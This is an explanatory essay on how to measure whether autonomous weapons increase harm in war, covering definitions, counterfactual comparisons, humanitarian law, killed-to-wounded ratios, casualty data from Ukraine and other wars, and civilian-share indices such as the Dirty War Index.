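# Measuring whether autonomous weapons increase harm in war

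## What is being measured, and compared with what

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than the current argument about artificial intelligence. Landmines qualify, because the soldier who lays one does not choose who will step on it. So do the automatic guns that most navies have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Governments, soldiers and campaigners now disagree about extending the same principle to drones that search an area and attack vehicles or people that match a stored description.

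Whether autonomous weapons make war more harmful to people than the means they replace is partly a factual question that casualty counts should help answer, but so far the counts provide only loose evidence. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in select instances but not yet on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most casualty figures quoted for "drones" therefore describe aircraft that a human pilot controls by radio.

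### Who picks the target

A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose operator chooses and strikes the target. The small quadcopters that both armies fly in Ukraine are an example. A pilot wearing video goggles watches the drone's camera feed, chooses a target such as a truck or a trench, and steers the drone and its explosive charge into it.

Israel's Harpy, by contrast, is a loitering munition, meaning one that circles over an area until a target appears. Its crew launches it towards a place where they expect enemy air defences, and it dives on a radar whose signal matches its stored profile. This kind of trigger makes a weapon autonomous under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The definition covers any weapon,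 with or without artificial intelligence, that attacks when a sensor reading matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

Armed forces mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under a supervisor who can call off the attack, as the ICRC also notes. The weapons' record may therefore not predict how much harm they would cause in other settings. For example, a ship's gun may never have killed a civilian because it has mostly been used where there were none.

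The remaining category, the decision-support system, is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve; it does not fire. Israel's Lavender is the best-known case. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists it among systems that draw inferences from data to classify people or objects. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish the two technologies by how they lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, but the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only when a person acts on it. The software is also used earlier, while staff are still drawing up target lists, whereas the autonomous weapon is used only when the mission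 is carried out.

The separation between autonomous weapons and software that proposes targets for a person to approve is weaker in practice than on paper. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person who trusts the software too much can end up approving its proposals passively, so that the human step adds little except delay. When a crewed jet bombs a house that software proposed, a casualty monitor records an airstrike, so the data may not show the software's role.

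The hardest cases are drones that steer themselves only in the last seconds. A pilot's radio link often fails near the ground because of jamming or a hill in the way. Some drones therefore carry software that takes over at the end. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it. According to the ICRC, "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. In a United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks on these weapons, a delegate similarly argued that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that choice.

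A person chose the marked truck. But suppose the truck drives under some trees, the software loses it, and the drone locks on to the next truck it detects. The machine has then selected the target, perhaps two seconds before impact, and the wreckage looks the same whether a person or the machine chose it.

A UN-backed group of government experts addressed this distinction in September 2026, when it agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its description covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of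 what its designers intended. If attackers pick out a particular enemy formation themselves, they have chosen a specific group of targets. But if they name only a class of targets and the system finds members of that class on its own, the description applies.

Even then, people and the machine share the work of identification. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that people choose the criteria, build the profile and set how confident a match must be before launch, and the machine does the matching afterwards. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari describes networked systems in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another component validates it and a third attacks, with the roles changing as circumstances change. In such a system, nobody can say in advance which combination of components is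 the weapon.

A test of capability creates a problem for measurement because it classifies equipment, while harm comes from particular attacks. A drone with an automatic search mode may count as autonomous even when its pilot flies it by hand. Human Rights Watch names Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet as autonomous weapons. A researcher who counted every Lancet strike would still not know in how many the software had chosen the target.

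### Compared with what

Saying that a weapon increases harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened in the same war without that weapon. Nobody observes this counterfactual, so every such claim contains a guess about it, and people who disagree about autonomous weapons often assume different counterfactuals.

Suppose an autonomous drone attacks a supply truck near a village and kills four soldiers and a farmer. Without the drone, the army might have shelled the road and killed three villagers along with the soldiers, in which case using the drone saved two civilian lives. Or a pilot flying the same drone might have noticed the farmer and waited for the truck to move on, in which case the farmer died because the drone was autonomous. Or jamming might have grounded every piloted drone that day, with no artillery in range, and all five people would have survived.

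The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing an autonomous weapon with a different weapon can help a commander choose between them, but it doesn't separate the effect of autonomy from other differences between the weapons. A drone with a small charge may well kill fewer bystanders than a heavy shell, but it would do so with a pilot too. Only a comparison with the same weapon under human control isolates the machine's part in selecting the target. That comparison is hard to make fairly because armies want autonomy most where a pilot's link would fail, and many of those attacks could not be made under human control.

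Campaigners tend to have in mind a comparison with no attack, because it includes the killing that a new weapon makes possible. This comparison is also complicated, since a truck that nobody hits may be carrying shells that fall on another village the next week.

### More harm in which sense

"More harm" can mean that each use of the weapon hurts more people, that civilians make up a larger share of the dead, or that more people suffer in total over a month or a war. These measures can easily move in different directions. Suppose a force replaces its artillery with autonomous drones and, because the drones are cheap and quick to launch, attacks three times as often. Total harm could rise even if each attack hurts fewer people.

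| | Artillery | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per month | 100 | 300 |
| Civilians killed per attack | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Soldiers killed per attack | 1.5 | 1 |
| Civilian share of the dead | 25% | 20% |
| Civilians killed per month | 50 | 75 |
| All deaths per month | 200 | 375 |

The drones halve civilian deaths per attack and lower the civilian share of deaths, but 25 more civilians die each month and total deaths nearly double. A manufacturer and a human rights group could both quote this table accurately and reach opposite conclusions about whether the drones increase harm.

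The civilian share of deaths can also mislead when read alone. If each drone attack killed 0.25 civilians and 0.25 soldiers, the share would rise to 50%, even though each attack would kill fewer civilians and fewer soldiers than the artillery did. The share may rise because more civilians are dying or only because fewer soldiers are.

### What the law requires of an attacker

Many readers of casualty figures want to know whether the attacks were legal, which is a separate question. International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, has three main rules on attacks, all contained in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.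 Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, stresses that none of these rules forbids every attack that will foreseeably kill civilians. As worded, the proportionality rule weighs expected harm against anticipated advantage and does not mention the actual number of dead.

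The Rendulic Rule has the same effect, because under it lawyers assess commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. It is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to lay waste part of northern Norway in 1944 because he feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, given how the situation appeared to him.

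Outcome counts alone cannot establish a violation. A strike that kills thirty people may be lawful if the attacker checked carefully and had good reason to believe the building was empty. An attacker who expected to kill a crowd to destroy one truck may have acted unlawfully even if the crowd had gone home and nobody died.

Counts are still evidence of what an attacker should have expected, and unusually direct evidence when the weapon is autonomous. The user cannot know which target the weapon will strike, so the ICRC holds that the user must assess beforehand every strike it might make in the area and period in which it is active. Suppose past use has shown that a weapon mistakes one tractor in fifty for an armoured vehicle. A commander who knows this and releases it over farmland where it will come across a hundred tractors should expect it to attack about two of them. The legal question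 is then whether the military gain justified the farmers' deaths.

The kind of target affects the harm calculation. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be a civilian object again by noon. The ICRC uses the bus example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to explain why it wants states to confine autonomous weapons to targets like tanks, radars and warships, and to ban those that target people. States have not agreed to either. ABC News reported that the CCW's review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules.

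### Fewer mistakes, or more attacks

People who expect autonomous weapons to reduce harm mostly expect them to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. To test that, a researcher would need to compare the errors software and people make on the same targets, with the same view and the same time to decide. The data would have to include the times each correctly held fire, which casualty counts leave out.

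The researcher would also have to say which soldiers the weapon is being compared with. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that infantry clearing a trench can see and hear that a man is too badly wounded to fight, while a helicopter crew or a distant gunner often cannot, and that the law expects less of soldiers who can know less. A machine might be better than the gunner at recognising such a man and still be much worse than the infantry. The same article argues that machines can reliably recognise a clear surrender, such as a soldier laying down arms and raising both hands. The ICRC, by contrast, finds it difficult to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against the wounded and those surrendering. Trials could narrow that disagreement only to a limited extent. Human Rights Watch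 cautions that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

People who expect autonomous weapons to increase harm mostly think they will make killing easier and therefore more frequent. Human Rights Watch writes that target recognition and weapon guidance based on artificial intelligence are already lowering barriers to lethal force in Ukraine. Its briefing also cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype whose backers said at a 2025 exercise in Estonia that it cut the time to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes. Testing whether such weapons make attacks more frequent requires counting attacks and estimating how many would have happened anyway, and an error rate, however low, measures neither. Comparing units that received the weapon with similar units that did not, over the same months and on the same stretch of front, would keep the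 enemy and the jamming the same. This would give a better estimate than comparing attacks before and after the weapon arrives, since attacks also increase when an offensive begins.

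## How many die for each person wounded

Writers who argue that drones have made fighting deadlier often cite the killed-to-wounded ratio, which is deaths divided by surviving wounded. A ratio of 1:3 means that three people survive with wounds for each person who dies. Lethality is deaths as a percentage of all casualties, both killed and wounded. A ratio of 1:3 is therefore a lethality of 25%, 1:5 is 17%, and 2:1 is 67%.

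Reports sometimes invert the ratio or count the dead among the wounded. A comment under the Dupuy Institute's *wounded to killed ratios* (2016) gives Afghan forces a killed-to-wounded ratio of "3 to 1" when it means three wounded for each death. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated nearly 1.2 million Russian casualties up to December 2025, including 275,000 to 325,000 deaths. The Kyiv Independent's *A grim record?* uses this estimate to give a ratio of 1:3.7 to 1:4.3, but that compares deaths with all casualties. The ratio of deaths to wounded is about 1:2.7 to 1:3.4, a lethality of 23–27%.

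Neither number measures how many people a weapon hits. Bellamy and Zajtchuk, in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Conventional Weapons*, a chapter of a US Army medical textbook, complain that weapons designers use "lethality" to mean the power to cause casualties of any kind, while doctors use it to mean the chance that a person injured by the weapon dies. By the doctors' definition, the sword in Homer and Virgil has a lethality of 95% and a Japanese hand grenade of the Second World War about 6%. But the grenade injured six to eight people at a time and the sword only one, so a weapon with a higher lethality can injure far fewer people.

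### Battles and massacres

In *Mortality associated with use of weapons in armed conflicts*, Coupland and Meddings (1999) reviewed the published figures for wars and mass shootings between 1929 and 1996. In battle, between two and thirteen people survived with wounds for each one who died, so lethality ranged from 33% down to 7%. When gunmen fired at people who could not move, were in a confined space or could not defend themselves, fewer people survived with wounds than died, and sometimes there were no wounded survivors, so lethality was between 50% and 100%.

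Soldiers in a firefight mostly shoot from a distance at people who are moving, lying flat or shooting back. Someone firing into a locked room can aim at the head or chest and fire again at anyone who still moves. Coupland and Meddings attribute the higher death rate in such shootings to both the way bullets damage the body and the psychology of the person firing, and argue that understanding this combination can help investigators recognise war crimes.

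Suppose an army reports killing forty fighters in a village, and nobody can find any wounded. In battle, forty deaths would normally come with at least eighty wounded. The army may have shot prisoners. But the wounded may also have fled, or their comrades may have carried them away, so the ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a crime.

More recent data on mass shootings fall between the two patterns. *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed* covers 184 shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2023, in which 1,342 people died and 2,084 survived with injuries. That is 1.6 injured per death, or a lethality of 39%. Lethality across all such attacks is probably lower, because the study includes only shootings in which somebody died.

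### What moves the ratio

The share of people hit who die depends partly on the weapon. On the Pacific island of Bougainville in 1944, American researchers had ordnance officers identify the weapon that caused each casualty and required autopsies on the dead. Bellamy and Zajtchuk calculate from these records that rifle bullets killed 32% of the soldiers they hit, mortar bombs 12% and hand grenades 5%. Machine guns killed 58%, probably because they often hit the same man several times. Coupland explains in *Armed Violence* that the damage also depends on a bullet's mass, speed, construction and stability in flight.

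Even so, the lethality of bullets varies. In Bellamy and Zajtchuk's figures, small arms killed 26% of the American soldiers they hit in Korea and 39% of the British soldiers they hit in Normandy, while low-velocity bullets in Northern Ireland killed 8%.

Cover and armour can raise or lower the ratio of killed to wounded. A vest lowers it by turning a fatal hit into a survivable one, but raises it by stopping a fragment that would only have wounded the wearer, because that prevented injury leaves one fewer survivor in the count. Soldiers in the open have neither cover nor armour. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones now threaten anything within about 20 kilometres of the front. Many Russian soldiers therefore cross that zone on foot.

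Most people who die of war wounds die before they reach a surgeon. Among American soldiers in the Second World War, 24.5% of casualties died on the battlefield and only 3.4% after they reached medical care. Fast evacuation can therefore change the ratio of dead to wounded a great deal, and good surgery changes it further. In the American Civil War, hospital patients with a thighbone shattered by a bullet died far more often than patients with the same wound in the Vietnam War. Bellamy and Zajtchuk point out that this does not show that bullets had become less deadly.

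Their remedy is to count only deaths before any medical care, or at least to compare wars of the same era. The first method works badly where medics can't reach the wounded, because a soldier who bleeds to death over six hours in a trench counts as killed in action, just like one who died at once.

Drones also make it easy to attack the same person twice, or to attack the people who come to help. Ukrainian soldiers told the Kyiv Independent that Russian troops listen to their radio traffic and send a swarm of drones when they hear the word "evacuation". Coupland and Meddings warned that if a so-called non-lethal weapon disables a soldier, a conventional weapon may be more likely to kill that soldier afterwards. An autonomous weapon could also kill a wounded soldier without anyone intending it, if its software kept matching the soldier to its target profile.

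Governments can also set out to kill rather than wound. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that the country aimed to "kill 50,000 Russians per month", according to *Russia lost over 50,000 soldiers in September, Bloomberg reports* (Basmat, 2026). ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* reports that he set the target at 50,000 verified "losses". The verified losses he cited for December include the severely wounded, so this version of the target would therefore count soldiers who survive severe wounds. Ukrainian units also earn points for verified hits and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. This gives crews a reason to get a clear result on video, but no published figures show whether it leads them to strike wounded men again.

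The ratio also depends on who counts as wounded. American records from Vietnam include many soldiers whose injuries were too slight for a hospital bed. If those soldiers count as wounded, 12% of American casualties died, and if they don't, 23% did. For casualties from bullets alone, the figures are 30% and 49%, respectively.

A household survey from northern Ethiopia has a similar problem. *Prevalence, causes and outcomes of war-related civilian injuries in Ethiopia's war-torn Tigray* reports that 44% of injured civilians died, which is high for a war in which bullets caused two thirds of the injuries. But 298 respondents reported an injury, and the survey gives outcomes for only 240 people, all of whom either died or were physically disabled. If the other 58 recovered, the share who died would be about 35%.

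### Civilians in Ukraine

*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), a report by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, gives separate casualty counts for several weapons in October 2026. The mission counts only casualties it can verify, so its totals are minimums. The report records 448 casualties from short-range drones, including 68 deaths, which is a lethality of 15%.

| Weapon | Killed | Injured | Injured per death | Lethality |
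|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 5.6 | 15% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 3.6 | 22% |
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 6.3 | 14% |
| All causes | 372 | 1,981 | 5.3 | 16% |

Glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance and which carry far more explosive than a small drone, killed the largest share of the people they hit. The obvious explanation is their greater wounding power, but they may also have hit different kinds of buildings or landed further from hospitals. The difference between short-range drones and long-range weapons is too small to support a conclusion. With 448 casualties, chance alone could move the drone figure by about three percentage points in either direction, and the real uncertainty is larger because casualties from the same explosion are not independent.

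Lethality varies as much by place as by weapon. In the city of Zaporizhzhia, 31 people died and 103 survived with injuries, so 23% of casualties died. In the Kherson region, 6 died and 105 survived with injuries, a lethality of 5%. A local ceasefire covered part of the Kherson region for some of the month, and with only six deaths, two more would have noticeably raised the rate.

The ratio can also improve while a war gets worse for civilians. Between January and October 2024 the mission verified 1,805 civilian deaths and 7,704 injuries, so 19% of the casualties died. In the same months of 2026 it verified 2,957 deaths and 17,218 injuries, so 15% died. Deaths rose by 64% between the two periods, and injuries more than doubled.

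### Russian soldiers

Estimates for Russian soldiers are far higher. In March 2026 Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, cited intelligence assessments that 62% of Russian losses were killed and 38% wounded. A source in his office told the Kyiv Independent, which could not verify the figures, that until 2025 roughly 35% of losses had been killed. ArmyInform reports that analysts at Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian charity that equips the army, used open sources to estimate that the share had risen from 30% to 56% by late 2025. They found that the ratio in spring 2024 was still consistent with the traditional one killed for every three wounded.

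Claims about the share of casualties killed kept rising in 2026. *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, from the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, cites commanders who put the share at up to 70%, but acknowledges that no official statistics exist. Militarnyi's *Russia's Losses Reached 50,000 in September, NATO Estimates* (2026) reports that a NATO official gave Bloomberg an estimate of more than 50,000 Russian losses that month, including up to 28,000 dead, or at most 56%. h.ua's *НАТО оцінило вересневі втрати Росії у понад 50 тисяч осіб* (2026) adds that Bloomberg could not verify the estimate.

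Almost all of these figures come from Ukraine or from NATO, whose members arm it, and Russia has published no official casualty figures since the first months of the invasion. The estimates also differ widely on the share of losses who died. Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* puts Russian losses in 2025 at 418,000, of whom 182,000, or 44%, were killed. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, estimated 416,550 losses for the same year, of whom about 110,000, or 26%, were killed.

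| Whose estimate | Period | Killed as a share of losses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | February 2022 to December 2025 | 23–27% | Kyiv Independent |
| Syrskyi | 2025 | 26% | Euromaidan Press |
| Euromaidan Press | 2025 | 44% | Euromaidan Press |
| Come Back Alive | Late 2025 | 56% | ArmyInform |
| Zelensky | Early 2026 | 62% | Kyiv Independent |
| NATO official | September 2026 | At most 56% | Militarnyi |
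| Ukrainian commanders | September 2026 | Up to 70% | UNITED24 Media |

The figures probably disagree partly because only some of them count lightly wounded soldiers. The Ukrainian General Staff's running total of Russian losses includes all the wounded and missing, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*, and Syrskyi's low percentage for 2025 is based on a total of that kind. But Ukraine's video-verified figures cover only soldiers killed or severely wounded. Zelensky used this narrower category in late March, when UNITED24 Media reported 89,000 Russians "killed or seriously wounded" in three months. If the 62% describes the same category, it excludes lightly wounded soldiers who returned to the front.

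Leaving out light wounds makes deaths a high percentage of losses in any war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, notes that armies in the Second World War discharged 0.55 soldiers on health grounds for each one killed, and that the figure for the Soviet war in Afghanistan was about 0.66. Deaths were therefore 65% of the combined total of dead and discharged in the Second World War, and 60% in Afghanistan. Zelensky's split of 62% dead to 38% wounded, or 0.61 wounded for each death, falls between the two. His figure is about what older wars give when the lightly wounded are left out, although it looks like a break with a century of warfare.

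The September numbers raise the same suspicion. Rushton reports a General Staff count of 46,230 Russians killed or "irrecoverably wounded" that month. NATO estimated a little over 50,000 losses in all, which leaves only about 4,000 lighter wounds. Bellamy and Zajtchuk report that slight wounds outnumbered serious ones by 52 to 29 among German soldiers hit by artillery on the eastern front in the Second World War. Either drones now cause almost no light wounds, or NATO's total also leaves most of them out.

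Some of the death tolls add no independent evidence. For June 2026, Euromaidan Press gives about 39,300 Russian losses, of which "potentially" 26,200 were deaths. That is exactly two thirds, so Euromaidan Press appears to have calculated the deaths from the total by assuming two deaths for each person wounded. If that ratio comes from a count of severe casualties and the total includes light ones, this overstates the deaths. For the war up to the end of 2025, CSIS and Euromaidan Press give almost the same total losses, about 1.2 million, but CSIS gives at least 110,000 fewer deaths.

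The share of Russian casualties who die has probably risen. Witnesses and analysts agree that evacuation has become much harder, and the same source in Zelensky's office put the share killed at 35% before 2025, although the counting method may have changed since. British intelligence also estimates a high toll, 500,000 Russian dead by May 2026, but it assumed the usual two or three wounded for each death when it calculated total losses. A rise from about 25% to somewhat above a third would fit most of this evidence. The claim of a rise to 60% depends on figures that nobody outside the Ukrainian government can check.

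Drone footage usually shows what hit a soldier, whereas a review cited by Bellamy and Zajtchuk found the weapon misidentified in at least a quarter of the American records from Vietnam that it checked. The footage is much worse at showing whether a man lying still is dead, and it misses some casualties entirely. Syrskyi told Forces News that the verified count omits soldiers whom drones killed or badly injured out of sight, for instance inside bunkers.

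### Similar weapons, opposite ratios

Euromaidan Press' *Russia's war is getting cheaper* gives Ukraine's reported ratio of killed to wounded as 1:5, a lethality of 17%, and puts the Russian ratio for 2025 at 1:1.3, or 43%. Both armies face the same kinds of drone, and the article attributes the difference to evacuation. Ukrainian units use interceptor drones and ground robots to bring out the wounded, while Russian commanders often refuse to send anyone. The real gap may be smaller, because an army has good reason to report its own losses favourably and Ukrainian soldiers have described carrying a wounded comrade out as suicidal.

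The civilians' 15% is close to the Ukrainian soldiers' figure and far below any recent estimate for Russian soldiers. Small drones with explosive charges caused casualties in all three groups. But an ambulance can usually reach an injured civilian in a city, and a UN monitor can record even slight injuries afterwards. A Russian infantryman with the same wounds, ten kilometres into a zone that drones watch all day, may die of them, and if he recovers, Ukraine may never count him. The ratio therefore depends on who was hit, where, and how the casualties were recorded, as well as on the weapon.

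Terrorist attacks provide a comparison outside war. Alruqi (2026), in *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, calculated deaths per wounded survivor from the Global Terrorism Database, an American record of more than 200,000 incidents between 1970 and 2020. Attacks with firearms killed 1.76 people for each survivor they wounded, or 64% of those hit. Attacks with explosives killed 0.38, or 28%. Firearms were also deadlier than explosives per person hit on Bougainville, so the weapon has some influence within one setting. But firearms were roughly twice as lethal in terrorist attacks as in Bellamy and Zajtchuk's wars, where bullets mostly killed between a quarter and two fifths of the soldiers they hit. Terrorists often shoot unarmed people at close range.

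The setting has an even clearer effect on attacks with knives and machetes. Groups killed 2.67 people for each one they wounded, a lethality of 73%, while lone attackers killed 0.34, a lethality of 25%. Kidnappers, whose victims could not run, killed 5.5 for each person wounded. When Alruqi leaves out Algeria and sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the attacks were massacres in civil wars, the overall ratio for edged weapons falls from 2.45 to 1.38.

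Alruqi's statistical margins are very narrow, 1.74 to 1.78 for firearms, but they reflect only the number of cases and don't allow for unrecorded injuries. The database lists 206 dead and no wounded for each of two Algerian massacres in 1997, and some of those zeros may be missing records. The database also counts attackers among the casualties.

### Cruelty, accuracy or lost medical care

Suppose artillery hits 100 soldiers, of whom 25 die and 75 survive. A year later, after drones have replaced the artillery, 45% of the soldiers hit die. The drones may be keeping medics away, so that 20 soldiers who would have reached a hospital bleed to death. Pilots may be going back to kill 20 wounded men. Or the drones may be hitting only the soldiers they aim at, so that the same 25 die but only 30 others are wounded.

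Lethality rises to 45% whether medics cannot reach the wounded, pilots kill the wounded, or the weapon is more accurate. In the first two cases, 45 soldiers die instead of 25. In the third, the number of deaths stays the same and 45 fewer people are wounded. Campaigners who cite the rise as evidence of cruelty may therefore be wrong, as may manufacturers who credit it to accuracy.

Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies at the University of St Andrews, told the Kyiv Independent it was plausible that two Russians were being killed in Ukraine for each one wounded, because the drones are accurate and the wounded are very hard to evacuate. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, added that a small drone often carries enough explosive to kill a soldier outright, that Russian commanders rarely risk men to rescue the wounded, and that an attacking army has more trouble reaching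 medical help than one in prepared positions. Neither estimated how much each cause contributes.

Researchers could separate the causes with more detailed records. Bad weather sometimes grounds small drones while the artillery keeps firing. If shells killed a larger share of the soldiers they hit on days when drones could fly, the extra deaths would point to failed evacuation, because the shells were the same. The comparison would need care, since armies also move and attack differently in fog. The best evidence on whether drones kill soldiers who are already wounded would be footage showing how many drones struck each soldier and whether he could still fight when the last one hit.

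### Wounds that do not kill

Treaties forbid weapons that cause "superfluous injury" or unnecessary suffering, but don't say how to measure either. In *The Effect of Weapons*, Coupland (1996) tried to develop a measure from the records of 17,068 wounded patients in Red Cross hospitals and from military statistics, which showed that 18–22% of casualties since the Second World War had died in the field. Coupland's nine warning signs of such weapons include a field death rate above 25%, a hospital death rate above 7%, very large wounds in more than 10% of the survivors who reach hospital, and inevitable permanent disability.

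The limit on field deaths is hard to apply. Bellamy and Zajtchuk estimate that 34% of the American soldiers hit by small arms in the Second World War died before any care reached them, so an ordinary rifle would exceed the limit. The drones that Ukraine uses against Russian soldiers might exceed it too, but if that is because ambulances can't reach the wounded, the same drones would fall within the limit in a town with a hospital.

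Coupland's hospital data avoid much of this difficulty because they compare patients admitted to the same hospitals within 24 hours of injury. They also cover one autonomous weapon, the landmine. In hospital, 3.9% of patients with mine injuries died, compared with 4.9% of those with bullet wounds. But survivors who lost a leg to a mine averaged 32 days in hospital and four operations, and three quarters of them needed blood. Survivors of bullet wounds averaged 18 days and about two operations, and one in six needed blood.

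Hospital deaths alone are a poor basis for comparing mines with rifles, because the hospitals could not count people who died before arriving. Mines would look less deadly than rifles by that measure, but Coupland notes that one type of mine, which springs out of the ground and scatters fragments, kills everyone who sets it off.

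## What share of the casualties are civilians

The civilian share is the percentage of people killed who were civilians. It is the usual measure of who was killed, which a killed-to-wounded ratio doesn't show. Reports often give a ratio of civilians to fighters instead. A ratio of one to one is a civilian share of 50%, two to one is 67%, and five to one is 83%.

The civilian share is easy to misread because it depends on how many fighters die as well as how many civilians do. Suppose 100 people die in the first month of a war, 50 of them civilians, and 200 die in the second, 80 of them civilians. Civilian deaths rise by 60%, but their share falls from 50% to 40% because fighter deaths rise faster, from 50 to 120.

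### The Dirty War Index

*The Dirty War Index* (Hicks and Spagat, 2008) generalizes this kind of percentage. The index is the number of "dirty" cases divided by the number of all cases, multiplied by 100. A dirty case is an outcome that the laws of war forbid, such as torture, or one that armies ought to keep as rare as possible, such as injury to a child. If the dirty cases are civilian deaths and the total is all deaths, the index is the civilian share of deaths.

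Hicks and Spagat applied their index to one-sided attacks in Colombia's civil conflict between 1988 and 2005. Illegal paramilitary groups scored 99, guerrillas 46 and government forces 45. Hicks and Spagat suggest that the paramilitaries targeted civilians on purpose, because they killed people at close range in massacres. The guerrilla and government scores are harder to interpret. The data leave out clashes in which both sides fought, where most of the dead were probably fighters, so an index for the whole war would be lower.

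The same formula can compare weapons. In Chechnya, children made up 15% of the casualties from anti-tank mines, 22% from anti-personnel mines, 29% from unexploded ordnance and 30% from booby traps. Hicks and Spagat conclude that unexploded ordnance and booby traps are more dangerous to children than landmines, but the percentages don't quite support that. Anti-personnel mines killed or injured 223 children and booby traps 65, so a ban on booby traps would have spared far fewer children than a ban on mines. To say which device was more dangerous, a researcher would need to know how many of each there were.

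Two index values are also comparable only if they have the same denominator. For the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between 2000 and 2007, Hicks and Spagat give Israeli forces a score of 5 for killing women and girls and Palestinians a score of 40. The 5 is the percentage of women and girls among all the Palestinians whom Israeli forces killed, including fighters, while the 40 is the percentage among only the Israeli civilians killed. Counting the Israeli soldiers who died, most of them presumably men, would lower the 40.

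Hicks and Spagat advise researchers not to adjust the index for local conditions. They argue that an army fighting where half of the people are children should take more care not to kill children, and can't use the population's age as an excuse. This rule is reasonable for judging an army but bad for judging a weapon, because if a force sends autonomous drones after trucks in open desert and fires its artillery at a town, the drones will have the lower index even if they are no better at telling civilians from soldiers.

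In a commentary with the same title, Taback (2008) raised statistical objections. Most casualty data come from hospitals or the press, which do not record a representative sample of victims. Some records omit the weapon, or whether the victim lived. Others give only a minimum number of deaths, and if the civilian count is a minimum but the total is not, the index will be too low. The total may also be unknown. Taback could not calculate an index for rape in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because nobody knew how many people each armed group had come into contact with. Small values are also hard to compare, and Taback doubts whether a group that scores 3 is fighting a cleaner war than one that scores 6.

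Hicks and Spagat note that undercounting distorts a percentage less than a total, because the error cancels out if the same proportion of every kind of case is missing. Taback agrees but points out that researchers rarely know what proportion is missing. For the civilian share, the error cancels out only if civilian and fighter casualties are equally likely to go unrecorded. That would not be true if an armed group hid its losses or its members died in collapsed tunnels.

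### Allowing for the size of each group

The civilian share of casualties also depends on the mix of civilians and fighters in the area attacked. If fighters are 2% of the population and bombs fall at random, about 98% of the dead will be civilians. If fighters are a third of the people in a besieged town, about 67% of the dead will be civilians under the same random bombing.

One remedy is to compare death rates. In *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios*, Ayoub, Chemaitelly and Abu-Raddad (2024) proposed an "index of killing civilians" that appears to do this. It divides the civilian death rate by the combatant death rate. Using the age and sex of the dead in several wars between Israel and armed groups in Gaza, they estimated the index at 0.61 for 2008–09, 0.96 for 2014 and 7.01 for the first three weeks of the war that began in October 2023.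 They treat a value of 1 or more as robust evidence that civilians are the "primary focus" of a conflict.

The index is the number of dead civilians divided by the number of dead fighters, and it does not allow for the size of each group. In the model, both rates apply to everyone of a given age and sex, whether they fight or not, so the population cancels out. The published figures confirm this. For 2008–09, combatants account for 62.1% of deaths in the model and civilians for the remaining 37.9%, and 37.9 divided by 62.1 is 0.61. An index of 1 therefore means a civilian share of 50%, and an index of 7 means a share of about 88%.

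The threshold is therefore less meaningful than it looks. *Estimating the Number of Civilian Casualties in Modern Armed Conflicts* (Khorram-Manesh, Burkle and colleagues, 2021) puts the civilian share in the Korean War at 74%, which would be an index of 2.8. By Ayoub and colleagues' criterion, civilians would also have been the primary focus of that war.

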